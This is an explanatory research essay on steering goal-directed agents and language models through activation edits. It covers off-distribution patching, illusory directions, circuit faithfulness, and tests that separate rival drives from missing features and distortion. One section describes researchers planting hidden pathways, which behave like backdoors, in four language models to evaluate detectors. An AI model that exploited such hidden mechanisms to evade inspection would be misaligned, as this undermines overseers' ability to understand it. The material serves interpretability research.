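An edit can fail even if researchers have found every goal feature and the agent has no competing drive. Later layers learn to process only the activity that earlier layers produce during training, so they may not respond sensibly when an edit creates a different kind of activity. When Mini and colleagues wrote +5.5 into one cheese channel, for instance, the later layers received a strong signal from that channel without matching signals from the other ten.

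If this is why an edit fails, its success rate doesn't measure how completely the goal features have been found. Suppose editing all of an agent's goal features redirects it in 98% of decisions when the later layers work normally, but in 79% of mazes the edit disrupts those layers so badly that the agent picks one of two branches at random. The success rate would be 0.21 × 98% + 0.79 × 50%, or about 60%. The agent would look partially steerable even though it has one drive and the researchers have found all the features for it.

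### How copying real values can create an unreal state

Activation patching copies only values that a network has actually produced, but it can put them together in new combinations. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use a simple proof to show how far this can move a network from its natural activity.

Take a layer with only two activations, and suppose that natural inputs produce states anywhere in a disc of radius $r$ around a center $c$. The source run is at $c + u$ and the run to be edited is at $c + v$, with both inside the disc. A patch copies the first activation from the source and leaves the second alone, so the new state is

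$$\hat{h} = c + (u_1, v_2), \qquad \|\hat{h} - c\|^2 = u_1^2 + v_2^2$$

If $u$ and $v$ are both inside the disc, $u_1^2 + u_2^2$ and $v_1^2 + v_2^2$ are at most $r^2$, but $u_1^2 + v_2^2$ can be larger. If the source is at the right-hand edge, with $u = (r, 0)$, and the other run is at the top, with $v = (0, r)$, the patched state is at $(r, r)$ relative to the center. Each of these two values occurs naturally, but they never occur together, because the patched state is $\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$ from the center, 41% farther than the farthest natural state.

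Grant and colleagues extend the proof to any number of activations. Patching is certain to stay inside the natural region only if every combination of individually natural values is also natural. Among convex regions, only a box with its sides parallel to the activation axes meets this condition.

The proof shows only that some patches must leave the region. If natural states fill the disc evenly and the two runs are independent, about 9% of patches land outside. In a real network, the share depends on how closely the patched activations normally vary with the others. For example, a patch to the maze agent's cheese channels could represent cheese at a location where the remaining channels represent a wall, and no real maze has cheese inside a wall.

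### How far common edits stray

To see whether this happens in practice, Grant and colleagues tested three common methods on language models with seven or eight billion parameters. The first adds the average difference between two groups of activations. The second replaces activations with their reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder. The third, *distributed alignment search* (DAS), uses gradient descent to learn which directions in a layer to patch so that the output changes as intended.

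Grant and colleagues measured how far, on average, edited activations would have to move to match a set of natural ones. With all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between two sets of natural activations. Edits with high success rates also strayed. Because the measurement compares whole sets of activations, it doesn't show what share of individual edits left the natural region. Grant and colleagues stress that straying doesn't by itself invalidate a method.

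### Edits that damage later computation

Experiments that change only the route an edit takes provide the clearest evidence that a good feature can give bad results. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked a language model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers formed a loop in the order of the week. They then moved the model's activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the loop or in a straight line across it.

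Both routes start and end at the same activations. The model's answer shifted smoothly through the days in between along the loop, but jumped between days that aren't neighbors along the straight line. Near the middle of the straight line, the model sometimes gave more probability to unrelated words than to any single day. Across four such tasks, the straight route took the model's outputs about 2.8 times as far from its natural outputs as the loop did. A team that tested only the midpoint of the straight line might have concluded that the activations had little to do with days of the week.

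Wurgaft and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that predicts the next video frame of Mountain Car, a game in which a car must build momentum to escape a valley. Moving the network's internal record of the car's position along its natural curve made the predicted car climb the hill smoothly, while moving it in a straight line made the car blur and then jump to its destination. Mountain Car is closer to the maze agent's task than a question about weekdays is, but this network only predicts frames and doesn't choose actions.

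Another approach is to repair an edit after making it. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model on a billion activations from a language model. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic examples, so adding some noise to an edited activation and having the diffusion model remove it pulls the activation back toward natural ones. When the team steered the language model with 500 randomly chosen features from a sparse autoencoder, this repair step made it express the intended concepts more strongly at the same level of fluency.

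The features were the same with and without the repair, so some of the original failures must have come from how the edits changed the model's activity. But the repair may have improved the edit's direction as well as making the edit more natural.

Unnatural activity can worsen a model's predictions even without any attempt to steer it. When Luo and colleagues replaced a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's prediction error rose by 0.20. It rose by only 0.05 when they used the diffusion model's reconstructions. They suspect that the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions are farther from natural activity.

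*Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that stronger steering always moves activations farther from their natural region, and that later layers then decode them less reliably. These assumptions would fit the Sokoban results, where the strongest edits succeeded less often than moderate ones.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Leaving the natural region doesn't always matter. Grant and colleagues call a divergence *harmless* if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, if the next layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$, and an edit adds a vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and the layer's output stays the same.

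A divergence is *pernicious* if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but influences behavior when an edit activates it. The edit may then succeed through a mechanism that the network never uses on natural inputs. This may not matter to someone who only wants to control an agent, but it undermines a claim to have found how the agent normally pursues its goal.

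Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network in which four activations feed three units:

$$\begin{aligned} a_1 &= \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) \\ a_2 &= \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5) \\ a_3 &= \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) \end{aligned}$$

The network outputs class A if its units add up to more than zero, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. To turn B into A, the edit adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

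| State | Activations | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Edited B, case 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Edited B, case 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
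| Average of the A states | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

The edit works both times, a success rate of 100%. But in case 1 it works only because of $a_3$, which is zero in every natural state. If researchers move each edited state to the nearest point between the two natural A states, they get the average in the last row, and the edit fails both times. Grant and colleagues think this confirms that the original edit worked because it diverged from natural states.

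However, the average isn't a natural state either. Copying all four activations from a real A state would succeed every time. So edits to the same four activations can have a success rate of 0% or 100%, even though those activations contain everything the network uses to choose a class.

A hidden pathway can also make an edit work in some situations and fail in others. Grant and colleagues add a class C to the network, and an input that represents context. Without the edit, the network never produces C when the context value is below 1. With the edit in case 1, it produces C at any context value above 0.75, because the unnatural activity in $a_3$ adds to the context input. Similarly, an edit might redirect an agent in every maze that researchers try, then send it somewhere unrelated in a maze with an unfamiliar feature.

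To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when they train DAS. They take natural inputs that already have the properties the edit is supposed to produce and average their activations to get a target, $h_{\text{CL}}$. The penalty is smaller when the edited state $\hat{h}$ is close to this target and points in a similar direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \frac{1}{2}\|\hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}}\|^2 - \frac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{\text{CL}})$$

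For the maze agent, the target could be the average activity in mazes with real cheese at the chosen square. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought edited activations closer to natural ones without reducing the success rate. In an artificial task with ten classes, training with a version of the penalty alone reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the edits also transferred better to classes left out of training.

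The penalty discourages both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues don't claim that it eliminates hidden pathways. The penalty also relies on averages, which can be unnatural too, as the tiny network shows.

### A dispute over illusory edits

Researchers had already argued about whether edits like these reveal anything about a network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network that copies its input $x$ to its output by way of three activations:

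$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

The input reaches the output through $h_3$. The activation $h_1$ follows the input but has no effect on the output, while $h_2$ could affect the output but is zero for every input. If researchers patch the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This exactly matches the output for input 5, even though $h_3$ hasn't changed, because the patch uses the variation in $h_1$ to make $h_2$ nonzero.

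Makelov and colleagues report a real case in GPT-2, using the same kind of sentence about Mary and John as Gong and colleagues. They used DAS to find a direction in one layer that seemed to carry the order of the names. Patching it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name. When they took out the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the figure fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole layer gave −8%, meaning the preference grew slightly.

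A direction in the model's main stream of activity, which all later layers read, gave very different figures: 140.7%, 127.5% and 123.6%. Anything above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend looking for features in such bottlenecks. They expect illusory directions to be common in layers between two parts of a network that communicate with each other.

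In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the mathematics but reject the word "illusion". They point out that Makelov's test would also reject $h_3$, the direction that obviously carries the input. Removing the part of $h_3$ that can't affect the output leaves only 20% of its effect, so the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They see such effects as a normal result of how networks spread information over many activations.

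Wu and colleagues also dispute the GPT-2 evidence. The supposedly illusory patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A measure based on the model's preference can mislead, because reducing the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often carry the same signal, so three that each removed half of the preference would together reverse it.

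Wu and colleagues are right that the test can reject a genuine feature, so a direction that fails it isn't necessarily illusory. But Makelov's team found an even more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. Such a layer hasn't learned anything about names, so it is hard to see how a successful patch there could show what the layer normally does.

### Hidden pathways planted in four language models

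The dispute is hard to settle partly because nobody knows which successful edits to a real network work for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by planting hidden pathways themselves. They used GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to about seven billion parameters. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after a phrase like "The keys near the cabinet" in one task, and "he" or "she" after a phrase like "The king from Paris said that" in the other.

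Each setup contained 24 planted units. A unit activates only when activity in some direction exceeds the highest value it reached on any of the test sentences:

$$a(x) = \text{ReLU}(u^\top x - b), \qquad b = \max_{\text{test sentences}} u^\top x + \delta$$

The planted units therefore have no effect on the unedited model, but they can change the answer when an edit pushes activity past the threshold. Liu and Chen could switch the planted pathways off and repeat a successful edit. If the edit then failed, they knew that its earlier success had relied on a planted pathway, which they call a *wrong-mechanism success*. They made 1,405,500 edits in 928 setups.

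They first tried to detect wrong-mechanism successes by measuring how far each edited activation was from natural ones at the edited location. One test used the distance to the nearest natural activation, and the other used the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural activations (local PCA). They scored each test by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

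| Test | Pathway visible in individual neurons | Every neuron within its natural range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the edited site | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projecting onto nearby natural activity first | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The distances did not help distinguish wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. In the "he" or "she" task, they scored below 0.5 in every model, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activity than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. A team that checked only whether its successful edits stayed close to natural activity could therefore mistake wrong-mechanism successes for genuine ones.

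The clamping test concerns later layers instead. For each answer, Liu and Chen recorded each later neuron's range on natural sentences that produced that answer. They then repeated the edit while holding each neuron within its range, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. A large drop means the answer depended on activity that doesn't occur when the model gives it naturally.

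This worked well for three types of pathway, in which the planted units acted directly on the answer, took over one existing neuron, or spread their influence over 64 neurons. Liu and Chen treat these as sanity checks because they cause the kind of unusual activity that clamping removes.

The hard case is a pathway that spreads over 128 neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only their combination is unnatural. Clamping scored just 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. First projecting later activity onto nearby natural patterns raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but they were only 0.48 for Qwen's pronoun choice and 0.57 for GPT-2's. Liu and Chen consider the problem unsolved.

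### Training an edit to succeed

DAS is especially vulnerable here because it learns whatever edit changes the answer most reliably. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that contained the more visible pathways, between 81% and 100% of its successful edits in the pronoun task got most of their effect from those pathways. The share was lower with "is" and "are", and in GPT-2 it was at most about 7%, perhaps because the model's own signal was easier to use.

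In GPT-2's pronoun task, adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers lowered the success rate only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But the share of successes that depended mainly on planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty had made the edit work through the model's own mechanism, a change that can't be seen from the success rates alone.

### Few signs of hidden pathways in unmodified models

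Planting pathways in a network checks whether a test works, but doesn't measure how often such pathways occur naturally. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to the original models, adding the GPT-2 name task for all but the smaller Pythia model. They counted an edit as suspicious if clamping removed more preference than the model typically has for its answer. For patching, average differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successful edits were suspicious in any model and task.

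They also tried a version of DAS that couldn't use the direction DAS normally finds or the directions in which the layer's activity varies most. In the larger Pythia model, with just one high-variance direction excluded, this search produced 2,232 successes, none of them suspicious. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that a genuine signal can extend over many directions.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one or four high-variance directions excluded, about 30% of the restricted search's successes with "is" and "are" were suspicious (49 of 154 and 47 of 155), as were 12% to 14% of its successes with pronouns. All the suspicious successes came from edits at the last word of the sentence. Liu and Chen call them only candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism and later layers may compensate for clamping in ways that exaggerate its effect.

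The low rates elsewhere are only partly reassuring. In the models with planted pathways, the same cutoff caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes from the more visible pathways, but it caught at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range. The test also covers only one type of neuron at the last word, so it could miss pathways elsewhere.

### Why the success rate doesn't bound the share of the goal found

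Liu and Chen tested only language models choosing between two words, so applying their results to an agent's goals is an inference. It seems most reasonable for edits trained to redirect an agent. When an edit is trained to send a mouse left, nothing in the training favors the mouse's own goal features over a hidden pathway that works better. Channels that researchers pick because they visibly track the cheese are less prone to this problem, but extreme values, such as those beyond the 99.9th percentile in the Heist experiments, can still cause trouble.

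If the inference is right, researchers can't use a 60% success rate as a lower or upper bound on how much of the goal they have found. In the shared-carrier model, the share $f$ of the goal's pull that the edit covers could then be anywhere from 0 to 1. In one GPT-2 experiment with planted pathways, Liu and Chen kept DAS from using the directions that normally carry the pronoun. It still succeeded 66% of the time, and every success depended mainly on the planted pathways. In Grant's tiny network, replacing all four activations with their class A average never succeeded, although those activations hold everything the network uses.

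## Experiments that tell the three readings apart

When an edit fails in some mazes, researchers can look for the cause by sending the agent to the same places in two other ways. They can move the real target and leave the network alone. Or they can patch the features they have found with values that the network produced when the real target was in the new place. Let $s_{\text{nat}}$ be the success rate when the real target moves, $s_{\text{patch}}$ the rate with recorded values, and $s_{\text{edit}}$ the rate with the hand-made edit. The hand-made edit's failures then split into three parts:

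$$1 - s_{\text{edit}} = (1 - s_{\text{nat}}) + (s_{\text{nat}} - s_{\text{patch}}) + (s_{\text{patch}} - s_{\text{edit}})$$

The equation always holds, because $s_{\text{nat}}$ and $s_{\text{patch}}$ cancel out on the right. It is useful because each part has a different likely cause.

- The *natural shortfall*, $1 - s_{\text{nat}}$, is how often the agent fails to reach the real target. Nobody has edited the network, so the cause must be a rival drive or limited ability.
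- The *patching loss*, $s_{\text{nat}} - s_{\text{patch}}$, is how much worse the agent does when only the known features carry the new target. This suggests missing features.
- The *hand-editing loss*, $s_{\text{patch}} - s_{\text{edit}}$, is how much worse it does when those same features receive invented values. This suggests distortion, meaning that the edit has put the network in an off-distribution state.

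Suppose the three rates are 85%, 72% and 60%. The 40% failure rate then divides into 15 points between 100% and 85%, 13 between 85% and 72%, and 12 between 72% and 60%. A team that blamed missing features for all 40 failures in 100 mazes could search for a long time, even though finding every missing feature would prevent only about 13 of those failures.

All three rates should use the same mazes, targets and definition of success. In these mazes, the unedited agent should normally go somewhere other than the target, or the edit will be credited with moves the agent would have made anyway. The best source for the patched values is the same maze with only the target moved. Mini and colleagues took their values from mazes with different walls, which may be why some patches changed the mouse's move even when the cheese was in the same place.

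### Where the split misleads

Every part except the natural shortfall can be negative. In the choice-rule example, an exaggerated edit succeeded 79% of the time, while the real target drew the agent 50% of the time. If a patch to all the features also succeeds 50% of the time, the hand-editing loss is −29 points. The edit has outweighed the rival, which could hide any harm the edit does through distortion. Researchers can reduce this problem by limiting the edit to values that the features reach when the real target is present.

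The patching loss can include distortion too, because patching only some features may create a mixture that never occurs naturally. One check is to patch the same features from a different maze that has its target in the same place as the original. If this disrupts the agent, some of the patching loss is probably distortion. But the check underestimates the distortion, since the patched and unpatched features still encode the same target location.

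The causes also interact. In the same choice-rule example, an edit that misses half of the goal's pull lowers success by 15 points when the rival has no pull, 23 when its pull is 2, and 7 when its pull is 4. So researchers can't infer from the patching loss what share of the features they have missed.

Averages can also hide failures. A patching loss of 13 points could mean that the patch failed in 20 mazes where the real target worked, and worked in 7 where the real target failed. It is therefore better to compare the results maze by maze, which usually also makes the estimates more precise. With a separate set of 100 mazes for each condition, the standard error would be about 6 points for the 13-point patching loss and 7 points for the 12-point hand-editing loss, so either loss could easily be half its apparent size. If some successes depend on hidden pathways, the measured losses will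 also be too small.

### Moving the real target and patching recorded values

If a rival drive causes the failures, moving the real target should work no better than the edit. If missing features cause them, moving the real target should work much better than either the patch or the edit. If distortion causes them, the patch should work nearly as well as moving the real target.

Moving the target can't distinguish a rival drive from limited ability. Arghal and colleagues tested their language-model agent in ordinary grids, with no key to distract it. It always chose a best move in open grids, but did so only 66.6% of the time in the most maze-like ones. An edit tested only in those mazes would fall well short of full steering even if the agent had no rival drive.

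They also decoded the model's internal map of each grid and checked its wrong moves against that map. On average, 58% of these moves would have been correct if the map had been accurate. This suggests many errors came from a poor map and not from a different goal. It isn't strong evidence, though, because there are only four possible moves and a random one would often be correct on the decoded map.

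### Adding features

If the researchers have missed features, adding them to the edit should raise the success rate until it approaches the natural ceiling. If a rival drive is the cause, adding features of the same goal shouldn't help, because there are none left to find. If distortion is the cause, the result is harder to predict, because editing more features could make the state more unnatural or could bring the features back into agreement with each other.

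Adding features usually makes the edit larger, so researchers need to rule out size as the explanation. Mini's team did this by comparing their eleven-channel edit with stronger single-channel edits.

The order of adding features also matters. In Sokoban, adding the box channels to an edit of the agent-movement channels raised success by 35 points, but adding the agent-movement channels to an edit of the box channels raised it by less than 2. A team that tried only the second order might have concluded that the agent-movement channels were nearly irrelevant, although editing them alone redirects the agent more than half the time.

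### Varying the strength

A stronger edit should succeed more often whether a rival drive opposes it or the edit missed some of the goal features, and both can produce the same curve. Suppose an edit gives the new target a pull of 2 and something else exerts an opposing pull of 2. The edit succeeds 50% of the time at normal strength, 88% at double strength and 98% at triple strength. The opposing pull could come from a rival drive or from unedited features that still point to the old target.

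If distortion is the cause, success should instead fall once the edit becomes too strong, so weakening an edit that is already past that point should raise success.

Experiments on robots have produced several kinds of curve. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered a network that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They wanted the robot to complete its assigned tasks more often in unfamiliar scenes, so their success rates measure skill as well as the choice of target. For each task, they trained linear classifiers to distinguish the network's activity in failed attempts from that in successful ones, then used the classifiers' weights as steering vectors. They tried five steering strengths, from 3% to 20% of the size of the activity they were editing.

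As the strength increased, success rose or fell steadily on some tasks, while on others it rose at moderate strengths and then fell. At the best strength for each task, the vectors raised average success on 15 simulated tasks from 44.4% to 66.2%. A random direction gave 44.0%, so the improvement depended on the direction of the edit.

We'd expect the success rate to rise and then fall with edit strength if the edit acts on a relevant feature but distorts the network's activity at high strengths. Lei and colleagues suggest that the robot may instead need a moderate amount of whatever the vector represents, in which case too much would be harmful even if the activity were natural. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking whether success starts to fall while the activity is still within its ordinary range. They would also need more data. With the team's 20 attempts at each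 strength, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so a small drop could easily be chance.

A curve that only falls doesn't prove the vector is irrelevant. When Lei and colleagues saw one, they tried reversing the vector's sign. On six of the 15 tasks, they ended up pushing the activity toward what the classifiers associated with *failure*, and success rose on five of those six. On the task of putting milk in a basket, success rose from 19% to 73%. The vector affected what the robot did, but it can't simply have represented success or failure.

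### Removing the rival or the old target

Removing things from the environment can distinguish a rival drive from missing features when the strength curve can't. In the example with two equal pulls, removing the rival raises success from 50% to 88% if the rival supplied the opposing pull, and has no effect if missed features did. Removing the old target produces the same rise only if missed features supplied the pull. If distortion is the only cause, neither removal should help much.

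Some rivals are easier to remove than others. Researchers can leave out an object like a useless key. They can't remove a maze's top-right corner, but they could choose forks where both branches end equally far from it.

Arghal and colleagues made this comparison without any edits, by running the model on their two-route grids with and without the useless key. The key drew the model to one route, but the model reached the goal 71% of the time with the key and 76% without it, a difference that could easily be chance in 100 pairs of runs. A rival can therefore change an agent's route while hardly affecting how often it reaches the goal, so researchers who count only arrivals could miss the rival.

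### Mapping the failures

If a rival drive causes the failures, the edit should fail mostly in mazes where the unedited agent also tends to ignore the real target. If the edit misses some of the goal features, failures should be most common where the old and new targets are down different branches. If distortion causes the failures, they should be most common where the edited activity is least like natural activity.

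These properties often go together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Mini's team had this problem when they studied the unedited mouse. Six distance measures each helped predict whether it would reach the cheese, but two were so strongly correlated with the others that their coefficients had standard errors about ten times as large as they would have been for uncorrelated measures. When the team fitted all six measures together on 2,000 random splits of the data, only three coefficients always kept the same sign.

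They also compared two mazes with the same straight-line distances to the cheese but different walking distances. Researchers could test an edit the same way, using pairs of mazes that differ only in how strongly the rival attracts the agent or in where the old target is.

Another option is to take an edit made in one environment and test it in a different one. Lei and colleagues took a vector made for putting a bowl on a plate and used it in a rearranged scene, where it raised success from 62% to 86%. In both scenes, the robot usually failed because it grasped the bowl badly. The edit did not transfer for alphabet soup, which the robot confused with butter in one scene and with salad dressing in another. The vector from the butter scene lowered success in the salad-dressing scene from about 59% without steering to 46%. So failures that look the same in a table of success rates may need different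 edits.

### Checking that the agent can still navigate

Recording where the agent goes when an edit fails also helps tell the readings apart. An agent with a rival drive should go to that drive's target, and one with missed goal features should often go to the old target. A distorted agent may wander or get stuck.

When Mini's single-activation edits failed, the mouse typically went to the top right. This suggests a rival drive, but cheese features that the edits missed could also have contributed. If those features pulled the mouse toward the real cheese while the edit pulled it toward the new place, its cheese-seeking would be divided, and it might go to the corner instead.

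A simple test of navigation is to change the agent's target to a place on its usual route. If the agent can't get there, it has probably lost some of its ability to navigate. In the robot experiments, Lei and colleagues sorted the 15 tasks by the usual type of failure. In seven, the robot usually failed by making a bad decision, such as picking up the wrong object, and in the other eight by moving clumsily. Steering raised average success by 25 points in the first group and 19 in the second, so a higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean that an edit has changed what the agent is trying to do.

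### Three agents redirected in 60 mazes

The table shows three invented agents. The hand-made edit redirects each of them in 60 of 100 mazes, but agent A has a rival drive, agent B has goal features that the researchers missed, and agent C's edit causes distortion. Except in the last row, the figures are successes out of 100.

| Test | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made edit | 60 | 60 | 60 |
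| Real target moved | 62 | 95 | 95 |
| Recorded values patched into the same features | 61 | 62 | 93 |
| More goal features edited by hand | 60 | 90 | 57 |
| Edit at half strength | 37 | 34 | 78 |
| Edit at double strength | 86 | 85 | 31 |
| Edit with the rival removed | 94 | 61 | 60 |
| Edit with the old target removed | 61 | 89 | 62 |
| Edited target on the agent's usual route | 98 | 97 | 64 |
| Where most failures end | At the rival | At the old target | No consistent place |

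Agent A has a natural shortfall of 38 points, agent B has a patching loss of 33, and agent C has a hand-editing loss of 33. The researchers have feature completeness for agent A because they have found all the features of its goal, but they would be wrong to claim goal completeness if they didn't know about the rival.

Changing the strength barely helps separate A from B. If the patch also created an unnatural mixture in agent C, it might succeed in only 65 mazes. C would then look like B in the first three rows, and the researchers would have to rely on the other tests. A real agent will probably have a less tidy profile than any of these because it can have more than one problem at once.

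### What the published studies measured

None of the main studies measured all three success rates in the same unit.

| Agent | Real target moved | Recorded values patched | Hand-made edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Per step, shown only as a heatmap | Changed 40% of decisions | 0.647 to 0.695 per step |
| Heist | Not measured | Not measured | Up to 94% of trials for the green key and 52% for the red key in conv4a |
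| Sokoban | Not measured | Not measured | 56% to 99% of levels, or 53% to 99.7% of decisions |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100%, because of how the team chose the grids | 0 of 456 decisions with one layer, all with every layer | Not tried |

The maze study comes closest to telling the three readings apart. Real cheese outperformed the edits, so the patching loss and the hand-editing loss must add up to more than zero. But we can't tell how much each contributes, because the patching result is a count of changed decisions, while the other two results are probabilities per step. The team could find out by patching recorded values at every step and calculating the same path probability. They would also need to leave the real cheese in the maze for both the patch and the edit, since removing it makes missing features harder to detect.

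The Heist agent's preference depends on which keys it already has, so a better natural ceiling for the green key than moving an object would be how often the agent goes straight to it after collecting the blue one. Researchers could record the network's activity at that point and patch it into a run where the blue key is still there. This seems worth trying because *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports that linear probes could identify the current target from conv4a 97.6% of the time, though the agent might not use that information to choose.

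The Heist study calls some of its edits "patching", but it used values chosen by hand, so those results belong in the last column. There was also some sign of distortion when the study added or subtracted a number throughout a layer. With the largest changes, the agent more often collected nothing, though it usually still collected something.

Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. both measured hand-made edits in Sokoban in detail, but neither measured a natural ceiling for them. Bush et al. varied the strength of their edits and checked navigation by counting only solved levels as successes. Putting a wall across the short route would give the natural ceiling. Researchers could also record the agent's activity in the walled levels and patch it into the original ones. The experiment looks feasible because Bush et al. show examples of the agent changing its plan when walls appear or disappear.

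The grids that Arghal and colleagues chose left no natural shortfall, so the patching loss was 100 points for each layer they patched on its own. Distortion could account for some of that loss. Their control runs can't rule this out, because the patched and unpatched layers in those runs wouldn't be expected to carry conflicting information about the right move. The obvious next step is to patch two layers together, then three, and so on, to see how many it takes to change the model's move.

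## What success rate would justify calling the goal explained

Suppose researchers improve an edit until it redirects the mouse in 95% of mazes. Whether they can say they have explained the mouse's goal depends on what they compare the 95% with and what they want the explanation for.

### Four possible standards

Researchers could require a high raw success rate, which is easy to check and rules out luck, but it wouldn't show that an edit acts on a goal. People who study *circuits*, small sets of components that carry out a task, already use cutoffs of this kind. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) counts a language-model circuit as faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the performance at stake. In a maze with 80 open squares, sending the mouse to random squares would succeed about 1% of the time, so a 95% rate wouldn't be luck. But editing the channels that hold only a Sokoban agent's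 next action, not its goal, worked 99.7% of the time.

A fairer standard is that the edit should succeed as often as the real target does, in environments that weren't used to find the features. If real cheese attracts the mouse in 70% of new mazes and the edit also works in 70%, the other 30% reflects how the mouse normally behaves. Showing that the rates match takes many mazes. When both rates are near 85%, testing each condition in 50 separate mazes gives the difference a margin of error of about 14 points, so finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that the rates match. With 1,000 mazes each, the margin is about 3 points. Even when the rates match, the failures can occur in different mazes. If the edit and the real target each succeed in 85% of mazes independently, their outcomes agree in only about 75%.

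Others would reject any success rate reported without testing whether the edited features are necessary. Redirection shows that these features can move the mouse, but the unedited mouse might rely mainly on something else. This objection seems right if researchers claim to have explained the agent, and less important if they only want to control it. That suggests a fourth standard, in which the required evidence depends on whether researchers want to steer the agent, predict its behavior, or rule out other goals.

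Research on circuits has produced more precise versions of these standards, and most of them could be adapted to goal features.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences about Mary and John, and found a circuit of 26 attention heads. To test it, they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. They call a circuit *faithful* if the average preference for the correct name is nearly the same when only the circuit works normally as when the whole model does. The whole model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 less, so the circuit recovered 87% of the whole model's preference.

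A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to do the task. A researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness. To catch this, they remove the same parts from the circuit and from the full model and compare what is left. The circuit is *complete* if

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

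is small for every set of parts $K$ in the circuit. They also want every part to matter. A circuit is *minimal* if, for each part $v$, there is some set $K$ for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large.

Suppose a mouse has two cheese features, A and B, and either one alone is enough for it to find the cheese. The mouse scores 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

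| Features the researchers found | Faithfulness | Score of the full network without them | Largest completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 100% | 0 | 0 |

A circuit that contains only A has nothing left when A is removed, while the full network still has B. Adding B to the circuit makes neither superfluous, because each matters once the other is removed.

There are too many sets $K$ to try them all. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, the gaps were small and the circuit looked complete. But when they built up a set head by head to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original preference. A cruder circuit that omitted the backup heads scored better on faithfulness than the fuller circuit, coming within 0.1 of the full model, even though it was much easier to prove incomplete.

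For the maze agent, researchers could build a reduced network where only the known cheese channels receive the cheese's location, and everything else receives activity from a maze without cheese. They would then disable those channels in both the reduced and full networks. If the full network still finds the cheese and the reduced one doesn't, the location must also travel through features that the researchers missed. As with any patch, they would need to check that mixing the activity hadn't disrupted the network.

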